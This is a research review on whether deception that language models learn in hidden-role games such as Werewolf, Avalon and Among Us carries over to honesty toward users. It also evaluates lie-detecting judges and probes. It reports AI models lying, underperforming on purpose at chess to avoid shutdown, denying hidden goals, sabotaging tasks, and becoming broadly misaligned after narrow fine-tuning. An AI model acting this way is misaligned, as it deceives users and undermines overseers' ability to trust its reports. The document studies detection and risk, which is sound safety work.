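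Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, trained a detector on 225 artificial games of Avalon. Each game had three good players, two evil players and no special roles. One good player, the Investigator, had to name the evil pair. Software chose the roles, votes and mission results, and language models wrote the speeches. Each speech had to follow one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, cherry-picking or misdirecting with the truth. A model also wrote the Investigator's reasoning, including how suspicious each player seemed and what the strongest suspects wanted others to believe.

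Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate this reasoning and was then rewarded partly for naming the right players. One version also learned to label the tactics. Saad and colleagues tested the detectors on 25 new artificial games and on 20 games between humans, which had six players and special roles such as Merlin.

| Detector | Named exactly the evil pair, artificial games | Named exactly the evil pair, human games | F1 score per round, human games |
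|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only, untrained | 24% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Reasoning only, trained | 64% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Reasoning and tactics, untrained | 48% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Reasoning and tactics, trained | 72% | 35% | 0.58 |

The best detector solved 18 of the 25 artificial games, as many as Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the human games, the trained detectors made better guesses from round to round, but there is little sign that their final verdicts improved, since the rise from 20% to 35% amounts to three games.

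The detectors may have learned some patterns specific to the software that generated the training games. In that software, good and evil players voted with different fixed probabilities and drew many of their tactics from different lists. Human players do not follow these rules. Saad and colleagues argue that the dialogue supplied most of the evidence, because mission results alone were enough to identify the evil pair in only 12 of the 250 games. But players' roles also affected how they voted and which teams they proposed, so a detector could have relied on those patterns.

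Some skill carried over from artificial Avalon games to human ones. Saad and colleagues did not test the detector on deception outside the game. They mention a benchmark with cases from healthcare and the economy as a possible next step. Its data has no hidden roles, so the detector would need a new task format.

### Judges that learn one kind of lie

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in August, gives a reason to doubt that such a detector would work outside these games. The study uses lies that open models told in 12 settings. None of the settings it describes is a hidden-role game. In one, the instructions threaten a chess-playing model with permanent shutdown if its rating goes above 1,200, and the model picks a worse move. In another, the model sees a series of examples in which a star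 marks the correct answer. It then chooses a wrong answer because it has a star, and justifies the choice without mentioning the star.

The researchers compared a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral version of the question, to check that it knew the truth. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them, so the researchers' labels did not reliably separate lies from confusion.

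Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether the assistant had lied. They trained the models on half of the lie types and held out the other half for testing. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than a Gemma model that was only prompted.

Whether lie detection carried over seemed to depend on how similar the lies were on the surface. Training on false denials of an ability involving ASCII text helped detect models that underperformed at chess, another case of claimed inability. But training on factual lies did not help detect lies told in role-play, which were the lies in the data most like a werewolf's. More varied training data didn't help either.

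Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations. A model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, so training could not teach it to report that cause. This would fit their finding that models judged a transcript better when asked whether another AI had lied. Some of the supposed lies may also be reflexes, which may have little in common with planned deception. Or a role may temporarily change what the model believes, in which case it is wrong to label its answer a lie.

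If the same pattern holds for games, a judge trained on Werewolf would be more useful in Avalon than for checking invoices, but this is a guess. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, and other methods may generalise better. General ability may also matter more than practice. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning, so a strong enough model may not need to train on Werewolf to judge lies well.

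### Probes in Among Us

Probes gave more encouraging results. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained theirs on the activations of Phi-4, an open model with 40 layers, in four steps:

1. They took a dataset of honest and dishonest texts and set aside 20% of it for testing.
2. They ran each text through Phi-4 and recorded the activations after layer 20 for the last ten tokens. Each token gave them 5,120 numbers.
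3. They rescaled these numbers using the mean and variance of the training data and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label.
4. They tested the probe on the held-out part of every dataset, including those it had not trained on.

If $z$ is the list of rescaled numbers for a token, the probe's estimate that the text is dishonest is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

Training sets the 5,120 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$, and leaves Phi-4's own weights unchanged. A token gets a probability of 88% when $w\cdot z+b$ is 2, and 12% when it is −2.

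The researchers used four datasets. TruthfulQA contains factual questions with correct and incorrect answers. DishonestQA has the same questions and answers, with an added instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. RepEng is a set of contrasting examples from earlier work on honesty. The last dataset consists of moves and speeches from Among Us.

Probes trained on the RepEng dataset, which contains no games, detected lying in Among Us with an AUROC of 0.94 and deception with an AUROC of 0.99. Probes on most of the model's 40 layers worked about as well as those on the layer the researchers had chosen. So a probe trained on simple examples of dishonesty can also detect it in a long game where nobody has told the model what lies to tell.

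Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested the opposite direction and report that probes trained on Among Us detect deception in the other datasets. The dishonesty in those datasets comes largely from instructions to pretend, so the result doesn't show that a game-trained probe would detect a model lying to a customer on its own initiative.

The probes trained on other datasets also failed on TruthfulQA. The researchers' explanation is that the model isn't trying to be dishonest when it processes wrong answers that someone else wrote. To check this, they gave Phi-4 the beginnings of wrong answers and let it continue. It completed "It is not legal to drive without" with a valid licence and insurance, rather than the false claim that Texans must wear shoes to drive. But it sometimes continued with the wrong answer, as it did with the claim that Henry VIII holds a turkey leg in his portrait.

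This explanation is plausible, and a lie detector arguably should ignore mistakes that the model didn't choose to make. But the explanation doesn't account for why probes trained on TruthfulQA did well in Among Us. If that dataset contains no intent to deceive, the probes must have detected something else, such as whether a text seems false. Their success suggests that impostors and crewmates may be easy to tell apart for reasons that have little to do with intent.

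### The lie or the role

The most obvious of these reasons is the role itself. An impostor's instructions include the words "You are an Impostor" and a list of all the impostors, and the model's activations during a later speech still reflect those instructions. A probe trained on RepEng has no training data from the game, so it can't have learned that the word "impostor" goes with the deceptive label. But the word means a deceiver, so it might still push the activations towards dishonesty, whatever the model goes on to say.

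Golechha and Garriga-Alonso raise this objection themselves. They reply that their instructions contain little more than the rules of the game, and they show the probe's score for each token. In their examples, the scores for an impostor and a crewmate diverge as the text reaches the model's reasoning and action, where deceptive planning would appear. The probe also reacts to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

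The reply doesn't settle the matter. The simplest instructions still name the role, and an impostor's reasoning usually mentions it again. Many of an impostor's actions, such as killing, also reveal the role, and 77% of the actions in the data are not speech. The researchers report AUROCs above 0.95 when the probes were applied only to the deceptive statement, without the private reasoning, but the model had already read its role by then.

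A detector that only recognised roles could produce the same gap between the two scores. If only impostors lie, a perfect impostor detector would have an AUROC for lying of $1-q/2$, where $q$ is the share of non-lying actions that come from impostors. With $q$ at 12%, it would score 0.94. The published scores don't prove that the probe detects roles, but they can't rule it out. Renaming the roles "A" and "B" would be a simple check, and comparing lying and non-lying actions within the same role would be a better one.

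Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also looked for deception with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many individual features, which software then describes in words. In Llama 3.3 70B, a feature described as promoting honesty had an AUROC of 0.967, and one for acts of deception had 0.851. The task here was explicitly to tell impostors from crewmates, so these scores measure how well the features detect a role. The other eight features they list did much worse, and four were no better than guessing.

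The researchers then tried to make impostors more honest by changing the strength of the best features. Small changes had no visible effect, and large ones made the model incoherent, with one steered impostor announcing that "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY". Herbster and colleagues later changed how the same model played Among Us by steering it with a different honesty direction, so steering can work in that game. The features that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found may be signs of deception without helping to cause it.

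### Whether a model in a role is lying at all

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) questions whether examples like these can validate a detector. The paper is mainly about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because she acts on what she expects her opponent to believe. A stick insect that misleads predators by its appearance is not, and neither is a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before.

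A model playing a werewolf could claim to be the Seer as a deliberate strategy or as a learned reflex. Training on wins could produce either, and a lie detector that works on one may not work on the other. To tell them apart, a researcher could change what the villagers know. Once the real Seer has proved her identity, a strategic werewolf should drop the claim, while one acting on reflex might still make it.

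Their second argument is that a model may treat a deceptive role as role-play, like an actor who says false things on stage without trying to fool the audience. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but it described its own ramrod-straight posture, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked it for the most likely job of the person who wrote such a prompt, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

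Instructions may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and found it very difficult to get the model to drop the claim. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its claim was not a lie.

Hidden-role games avoid some of these problems, because the instructions state a werewolf's true role and the game contains other players to fool. But the model may still internally treat a false claim as a line in a script rather than a lie, which matters for a probe because it reads the model's internal state. Some of the non-game training data also contains instructions to pretend to be dishonest, so the high scores in Among Us could reflect transfer from one kind of pretence to another.

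Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors generalise from simple cases to strategic ones, because there is a lack of clear examples of strategic deception. They do not claim that detectors will fail to generalise. Trying to detect known falsehoods instead of intent helps only partly, because it is also unclear whether fiction counts as a known falsehood.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on role-play directly. They had three models answer factual questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Many of the eight earlier probes they tried failed to flag these answers. The failures were worse when the true and false answers both followed the same character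 instructions, so that the instructions no longer gave the label away.

A werewolf is an easier case in one respect, because Boris's claim to be the Seer is false for both the model and the character, whereas the flat-earther character believes what it says.

Another of their tests raises a greater concern about probes trained on games. They asked a model for a sum and told it to put the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. Probes that had partly learned to track obedience to instructions got these cases wrong. All eight probes failed at least one of three such tests, but a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on more carefully balanced data passed all three. A model playing a werewolf follows its instructions when it lies, whereas a model that lies to a customer would normally be breaking them.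 A probe that tracks obedience instead of honesty could therefore do well in the game but miss lies to customers.

### Lies that come from training

The Among Us probes were used on a model that was only following a prompt. This research is motivated by concern about models that training has made more deceptive, and detectors seem to do worse on those. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that probes and detectors based on follow-up questions were close to chance in many settings of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark that covers both prompted lies and lies that models learned through training.

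Such results are hard to interpret if the trained models didn't know their statements were false. A model trained to call the sky green may believe that it is green, or may just repeat the claim. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose private reasoning shows that they know the truth. One states in its reasoning that the user is female, then tells her that it has no information about her gender.

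The researchers scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where 0.5 is guessing. Two probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's answers scored 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained lies. A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the comparison favours this detector because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they knew.

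The same could happen with a model trained to win as an impostor. A probe that works on Phi-4 today might stop working after such training, when it would be most useful. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think it is important to study whether simple probes can still detect more deceptive models, but they did not train such models.

More varied data may help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 28 families of examples, including deception games run with the same Among Us software. They labelled each example by whether the model knowingly says something false. The probes were very good at detecting hidden sabotage by AI agents that use software tools, and caught most of the trained models that denied having a hidden goal. Performance on the sabotage task kept improving with more data, unlike in the fine-tuning study by Hopkins and colleagues.

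This is good evidence that a probe trained mostly on artificial lies can work in more realistic settings. It doesn't show how much the games contributed, because they are a small part of the mixture. To find out, Hollinsworth and colleagues could retrain the probes without the game data and compare the results.

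## What the training studies tested outside the game

If a model trained to play a werewolf can also fool villagers it has not played against before, its training has carried over to new opponents, but only within Werewolf. How much such a result shows about the model's honesty depends on how different the test was from the training.

### Five distances

Suppose a researcher trains a model to play Werewolf, including roles like Boris's. The effects could reach five settings, each further from the training than the one before:

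1. New opponents. The model plays the same game against people or models it didn't train with.
2. New roles or rules. The village gains a Hunter, for example, or two more players.
3. A different hidden-role game. The model switches from Werewolf to Avalon without further training.
4. A non-game task that uses the same skill. The model haggles over a price or judges which of two witnesses is lying.
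5. Honesty towards a user. The model reports on its own work to someone who hasn't agreed to be deceived, in a situation where a lie would make it look better.

Tests at the first four distances mostly measure ability, while a test of honesty towards a user measures propensity, so the effects don't have to appear in this order. A model might learn Werewolf tactics that are useless in Avalon and still become more willing to say whatever earns a reward. Failure to transfer its skill to Avalon is therefore little reassurance that it will be honest with a user.

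### What each study tested

Most of the relevant studies appear in earlier sections. Another, *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), trained models that process both images and text on a version of the party game Who Is the Spy. Four civilians see a picture, while the spy sees a blank image. All five players give clues about the picture, and the civilians then vote on who the spy is. The spy has to work out from the others' clues what the picture shows and talk as if it had seen it.

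The table covers the main experiments in seven studies that changed a language model's weights.

| Study and game | Side trained | Did training reward deceptive speech? | Distances tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues, Among Us | Both, as separate models | Yes, when an impostor's message lowered suspicion. A crewmate's invented evidence also paid if it exposed the impostor | New opponents, new rules |
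| Xu and colleagues' 2025 agent, Werewolf | Both | Yes, when that kind of speech won games | New opponents |
| Ye and colleagues, Werewolf | Both | Yes, when the village didn't vote the werewolf out | New opponents, new role |
| Zhang and colleagues, several games | Varied by experiment | Yes for the Minion, when votes moved away from the Werewolf | New opponents, for the honest side |
| Stackelberg Speaker, Werewolf and Avalon | Both | Yes, when a speech made the wanted reply more likely | New opponents |
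| Saad and colleagues, Avalon | A detector for the honest side | No | New players, new roles |
| Wang and colleagues, Who Is the Spy | Both | Yes, when the spy's clues kept votes away from it | New opponents, non-game tasks |

None of these experiments measured honesty towards a user, so they don't show whether the training made any of the models less honest. None tested a model trained on one hidden-role game in another. Zhang and colleagues trained models on six games, including Secret Hitler and Spyfall, but they trained and scored each game separately. They call their Werewolf model's success against nine unfamiliar opponents a transferable capability, but note that it doesn't establish how the model would do against people.

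Ye and colleagues tested how well their model could identify werewolves by having it vote in 51 recorded games between humans. It chose a werewolf 73.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% before training and 76.7% for the human players. The skill carried over to people the model had not played with, but the test was still within Werewolf.

The researchers also claim generalisation across games, but they tested this only by replacing one Werewolf role, the Guard, with a Hunter, who may shoot another player when eliminated. With the Hunter, the larger trained model won 46% of its games against GPT-4o, down from 65%. Its average win rate against all opponents in the new version was 56.3%, slightly above the 50.7% of the model that had only imitated experts, so some of what it had learned probably still helped. But GPT-4o, which had no Werewolf training from the researchers, averaged 56.0%. If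 changing one role can eliminate the trained model's lead, its skill might help very little in Avalon.

### The nearest comparison

Without training any models, Ahn and colleagues ran the MASK honesty benchmark on the 12 models that had played their Minecraft version of Among Us. They expected more honest models to win less often as impostors, but none of their statistical tests found a significant link.

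With only 12 models, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant in a two-sided test, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate one. Even a strong correlation would not have shown that playing the impostor makes a model less honest, because the models' weights never changed. Such a correlation could just mean that some developers train their models to be more honest than others do.

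The best evidence of a causal link between honesty inside and outside a game is for transfer into the game rather than out of it. Casey and colleagues made a model more honest with examples from outside Four Bridges, and it then deceived far less in the game.

### Why the tests stop early

The people who built these agents mostly wanted strong players. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier Werewolf and Avalon agents as aiming to win within their own games. The main worry with that goal is that a model has only learned to beat its training partners, and playing it against new opponents is the right test for that. Its win rate doesn't depend on whether it would lie outside the game, for example to a customer.

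Sarkar and colleagues wanted models to learn useful communication without human examples. They were concerned that the crewmates invented evidence, but they left training for truthfulness to future work.

Ahn and colleagues ran the honesty benchmark MASK on a dozen models as a side check, so cost is not a good explanation for why the more recent studies didn't use it. MASK came out in March 2025, too late for the first versions of the papers by Sarkar's and Ye's teams, but well before Zhang and colleagues published theirs in October 2026. Zhang's team trained open models that anyone can test, so they could have run MASK before and after the Minion training.

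### Reasoning skills that left the game

Other researchers train models on games to improve them at something else. Liu and colleagues cite an early example, SPAG, a 2024 system that learned by playing Adversarial Taboo against itself. In that game, one player knows a secret word and tries to get the other to say it without realising, so they have to hide what the conversation is about.

For SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play against itself at tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn Poker, a three-card form of poker in which players can bluff. None of these is a hidden-role game. Its average score on eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no problems of that kind.

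Training on Kuhn Poker alone, a game with bluffing, produced most of the gain, raising the average to 43.4%. But the bluffing itself may have contributed nothing. The researchers found examples of the models using habits from the games in maths, such as working through a problem case by case and calculating expected values, and poker gives practice in both whether or not a player bluffs.

Part of the improvement may also have come from bringing out abilities the base model already had. Training it to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its score to 39.7%, which achieved more than half of the full gain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already a chatbot, gained only 2.0 points from self-play.

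Game training can also do harm outside the game. In SPIRAL, the same model plays both sides, and some roles win more often than others regardless of skill. Liu and colleagues therefore score each result relative to what that role usually earns:

$$A = R - b_{G,p}$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $b_{G,p}$ is a running average of the rewards for role $p$ in game $G$. If the first player in a game earns 0.2 on average, a win worth 1 counts as 0.8 for that player. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and left their reasoning blank, which removed the benefit for other tasks.

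An appendix by Sarkar and colleagues contains a more direct example of harm, this time from a hidden-role game. They tested their models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Training a model to identify impostors made it worse at this. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, rose from 6.2 to 7.3 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it rose for the other four sizes too. The training therefore transferred to how the models handled ordinary text, but LAMBADA doesn't measure honesty.

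Vision-Zero comes closest to the question about deception, because its game includes a deceptive role and its tests go beyond games. The spy's reward for its clues is

$$r_s = -0.1\,(v_s-\bar v_c)$$

where $v_s$ is the number of votes against the spy and $\bar v_c$ is the average number against each civilian. If three civilians vote for the spy and one votes for another civilian, the spy gets about −0.28. If all four vote for other civilians, it gets 0.1. The reward pays the spy for successfully pretending to have seen the picture.

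After this training, the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged as much as 44.5% on six tests of visual maths and reasoning, up from 41.1%. It also improved at reading charts. But the deceptive role may not have caused these gains. Wang and colleagues alternated between training the model to give clues and training it to vote. On one reasoning test, alternating scored two percentage points higher than training only on clues and one point higher than training only on votes. So practice at finding the spy seems to have helped at least as much as practice at giving clues, although the difference is small.

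Another part of the reward bears on honesty. A civilian gets 1 for voting for the spy, −1 for a wrong vote and −0.5 for answering that it doesn't know. Wang and colleagues write that this encourages the model to acknowledge uncertainty. But a civilian who picks one of the four other players at random also gets −0.5 on average, so one with any real suspicion scores better on average by guessing than by admitting uncertainty.

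The main tests of SPIRAL and Vision-Zero covered reasoning, knowledge and images, and none measured honesty. Their results suggest that what a model learns in a game can carry over to other tasks. But general reasoning skill helps with both games and maths problems, so its carrying over doesn't show that a willingness to lie would too.

### The case that training deceivers is low-risk

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso didn't train any models to deceive in their version of Among Us, but they list it as future work and consider it "relatively low-risk". They accept that deception mechanisms can generalise, but argue that the trained models would be no better than other agents at economically valuable tasks and that their deception would be restricted to the controlled game environment.

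The point about economic value presumably matters because nobody would have a reason to deploy such a model. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso didn't test this, and the other evidence is mixed. The LAMBADA result suggests that training on Among Us can make a model slightly worse at other things, while SPIRAL and Vision-Zero show that game training can make a model more useful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar training, with rewards designed for those jobs, could produce tutors, negotiation mediators and assistants that help teams agree.

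The claim that the deception would stay in the sandbox could mean that researchers would run the models only there. That depends on how people handle the models, which is hard to control once the weights are public. Ye and colleagues planned to release their Werewolf model openly under a research-only licence, but people could ignore the licence.

The other meaning is that the models would deceive only in the game, even if people used them elsewhere. The studies in the table didn't test this, and it fits poorly with the concession that deception mechanisms can generalise. Ye and colleagues make a similar assumption when they call bluffing in Werewolf "fundamentally different from real-world deception". They add that researchers should make sure bluffing stays in appropriate games, which suggests they don't expect the difference alone to keep it there.

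Some programs that learn to deceive in a game can't deceive outside it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) rates as minimal risk both the agents that Aitchison and colleagues trained in Rescue the General and Solly, a program that bluffs in Liar's Poker. The Rescue the General agents' method needs a fixed set of players with identifiable roles and a limited set of visible actions, so it can't work in an ordinary conversation. Solly bluffs only through its bids, and nothing carries over from one round to the next.

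A language model uses the same weights to write to a customer as to a villager in Werewolf. Researchers also can't assume that a small amount of bad training data is harmless. In experiments outside games, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that dishonest behaviour emerged when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning data was misaligned.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's conclusion is still reasonable for a small, contained experiment. Prompted commercial models can already deceive well, as the Blood on the Clocktower games showed, so a small impostor model that stays on the researchers' computers adds little danger. It could also help them test whether their lie detectors work on models trained to deceive. The argument doesn't extend to a company that adds hidden-role games to the training of a general assistant, because the company would deploy that model and most of its users would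 not be playing a game.

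## Whether other narrow training spreads dishonesty

The training studies in the previous section did not test honesty towards users. Other researchers have trained models on different narrow tasks, some competitive and some harmful, and then looked for changes in behaviour. This section describes their experiments, from most to least like a hidden-role game.

### Exploiting a cooperative partner

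In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each player gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other gets nothing. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's payoff over repeated rounds against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, which earns five points a round instead of three if the opponent keeps cooperating.

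They then gave the model three other tests. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. In the Social Value Orientation test, respondents choose between ways to split points with someone else. In the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire, they rate statements about their own greatness and their attitude to rivals. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic on these tests than before training.

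Like Werewolf training, this training rewarded success in a game whose rules allowed the move that hurt the other player. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that behaviour learned in a game stays there because the game permits it. But a defector doesn't have to mislead anyone, and none of the three tests measures honesty. Two of them also involve dividing money or points, so the model may only have learned to take the larger payoff. The questionnaire is less like the training task, but a model's description of itself is weak evidence of how it will behave. A werewolf's opponents are also trying to eliminate it, so lying to them may seem less like a betrayal than defecting against a cooperative partner.

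### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small chatbots, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts about the news. Each model wrote two messages per product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty audience members with different personalities, who commented on both messages and picked one. The model then learned to imitate the message most of them picked. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict their comments. It was instructed to stay truthful.

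GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The table shows how often it found misrepresentation in the sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Model and task | Before training | Trained on preferred messages | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Qwen, social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
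| Llama, sales | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Llama, social media | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. This makes some small changes look large. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, but that is only about five extra pitches in a thousand. If each figure covers one message per test item, the rise in Qwen's social media posts is the only increase clearly too large to be due to chance. Still, five of the six rows show an increase. The training also made at least one model more persuasive to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

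The reward depended on the effect on an audience, much like the Minion's reward in One Night Werewolf, not on whether a claim was true. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Another post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Like the evidence that Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates made up, these could be careless inventions rather than lies.

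The falsehoods also appeared despite an instruction to be truthful, so this kind of reward can make a model less accurate even without permission to deceive. But El and Zou tested each model only on new examples of the task it had trained on, which is like testing a Werewolf player only against new opponents. Their results are therefore not evidence that dishonesty spread to other tasks.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

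The best-known case of spread comes from training on coding rather than games. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. For example, when someone asked whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". Models trained this way also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and made false factual claims. This pattern, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad task leads to broad bad behaviour, is called emergent misalignment.

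The rate of bad answers varies greatly with the model, the training data and the questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that the most affected open model in the original work, Qwen-Coder-32B, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. Another Qwen model, which they trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time and incoherent ones less than 1% of the time. A reader who commented on their work puts GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers after the insecure-code training at 20% on the eight questions the original researchers featured most prominently, but only 5.7% on questions fixed in advance.

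The same reader argues that bad medical advice and bad relationship advice are similar, and that the low rates of misbehaviour after code training suggest it doesn't easily spread to very different tasks. Turner and colleagues reply that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting murder is a considerable jump. If the reader is right, Werewolf is a more worrying training task than code, because a werewolf's speeches are already conversation.

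On the other hand, the user who received insecure code had asked for help and had not agreed to be tricked. The models also learned by imitating examples and were not rewarded for winning, and most of the test questions were meant to detect malicious or extreme answers rather than lies.

### The same code, on request

Betley and colleagues also ran a control experiment that bears directly on sanctioned deception. They kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The code was identical, so the difference must have come from the requests. Betley and colleagues conclude that the misbehaviour spreads only if the training data implies malicious intent.

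The instructions call for a werewolf's lie, just as they call for the requested code, so the model can produce either without being malicious. If permission to lie works the same way as the request for code, training on Werewolf should leave honesty elsewhere unchanged. But it is unclear whether Emil's agreement to play has the same effect on training as the teacher's request, because Boris's false Seer claim is meant to fool Emil, while the teacher gets the insecure code she asked for and nobody is fooled.

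Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated this control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, by mentioning class materials and legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One answer to a question about gender roles was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no such answers with either wording. In GPT-4o, the rewording produced only 0.3% misaligned answers. Permission therefore kept the misbehaviour out of ordinary conversations, but in GPT-4.1 some of it still appeared when questions resembled the training requests.

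### Small amounts of bad data

Unlike these experiments, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* directly tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, using the MASK benchmark. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct or incorrect answers in coding, maths and medicine. On the part of MASK where the model has to provide facts, its honesty score was 56.9 after correct maths and 34.3 after incorrect maths. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. Fine-tuning alone can't explain these differences, because the models trained on correct answers were fine-tuned too. On the part of MASK about disinformation, however, the model scored slightly higher after incorrect maths than after correct maths.

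They then mixed incorrect medical answers into an ordinary dataset of instructions and responses. With 1% bad data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% relative to the original model, and Llama's fell by 8%. A second benchmark, DeceptionBench, counts cases where a model's reasoning agrees with its beliefs but its final answer contradicts them. Qwen's rate of such cases was 18.9% with clean data and 22.8% with 2% bad data. The published percentages imply about 180 questions, so the difference is seven answers. Llama's rate showed no clear increase until 30% of the data was bad, and at 50% it was again close to the clean-data rate.

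Another of their experiments is closer to training on Werewolf because it rewards the model for pleasing others. Llama played a therapist to simulated clients, who rated its replies, and then trained on those ratings. One version used KTO, the algorithm that Ye and colleagues used for Werewolf. When 10% of the clients were biased, so that their ratings could favour unethical replies, the deception rate rose from 27.9% to 31.1%, which is again a difference of only about six answers. With 5% biased clients, the score for providing facts on MASK fell from 48.0 to 41.4.

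In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different team from SPIRAL's, repeated the work on four open models with 27 to 235 billion parameters. When incorrect medical answers made up 1% of the fine-tuning data, the dishonesty rate on the same part of MASK was about 30 percentage points above the original model's for Qwen3-235B and about 24 points above it for Seed-OSS-36B. Reducing the share of bad data from 50% to 1% lowered dishonesty only modestly. Part of the increase could come from the fine-tuning itself, because these figures compare each model with its original version rather than with one fine-tuned only on clean data. The replication also isn't independent, because it comes from the laboratory that led the first study, shares some of its researchers and follows its experimental settings.

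In both studies, the bad data was wrong answers to people who wanted correct ones, and nobody had given the model permission to mislead them. Werewolf's rules allow lying. If such permission stops dishonesty from spreading, a small amount of Werewolf data in a large training mixture might not make the model dishonest outside the game.

### A changed character or a rule for the context

There are two main accounts of why the effects of narrow training would or wouldn't spread. On the first, training changes the model's general picture of its own character. One version is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. As *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* explains, it holds that a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of characters, and that later training picks out one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence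 about what kind of Assistant would produce that output in that context.

This can be written as Bayes' rule. Let $D$ be a deceitful character, $H$ an honest one, $x$ the context and $y$ the output that training rewards:

$$\frac{P(D\mid y,x)}{P(H\mid y,x)}=\frac{P(y\mid D,x)}{P(y\mid H,x)}\times\frac{P(D\mid x)}{P(H\mid x)}$$

Suppose a deceitful assistant would put insecure code in half of its answers, and an honest one would do so by mistake in 1%. One such answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is deceitful by 50. If the user asks for insecure code, both assistants would write it, so the odds don't change. Training doesn't perform this calculation, but the calculation gives a reason why the same code could have different effects depending on whether the user asked for it.

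The prediction for a werewolf's lie depends on how the model expects an honest assistant to play. If an honest assistant would claim to be the Seer as often as a deceitful one, the lie is not evidence of a deceitful character, and dishonesty should not spread. If an honest assistant would make the claim in 20% of such situations and a deceitful one in 40%, each example doubles the odds that the assistant is deceitful. Some evidence supports this second possibility. Several teams in the MindGames competition found it hard to get their models to lie as Mafia, and steering a model towards honesty made it a much worse impostor in Among Us.

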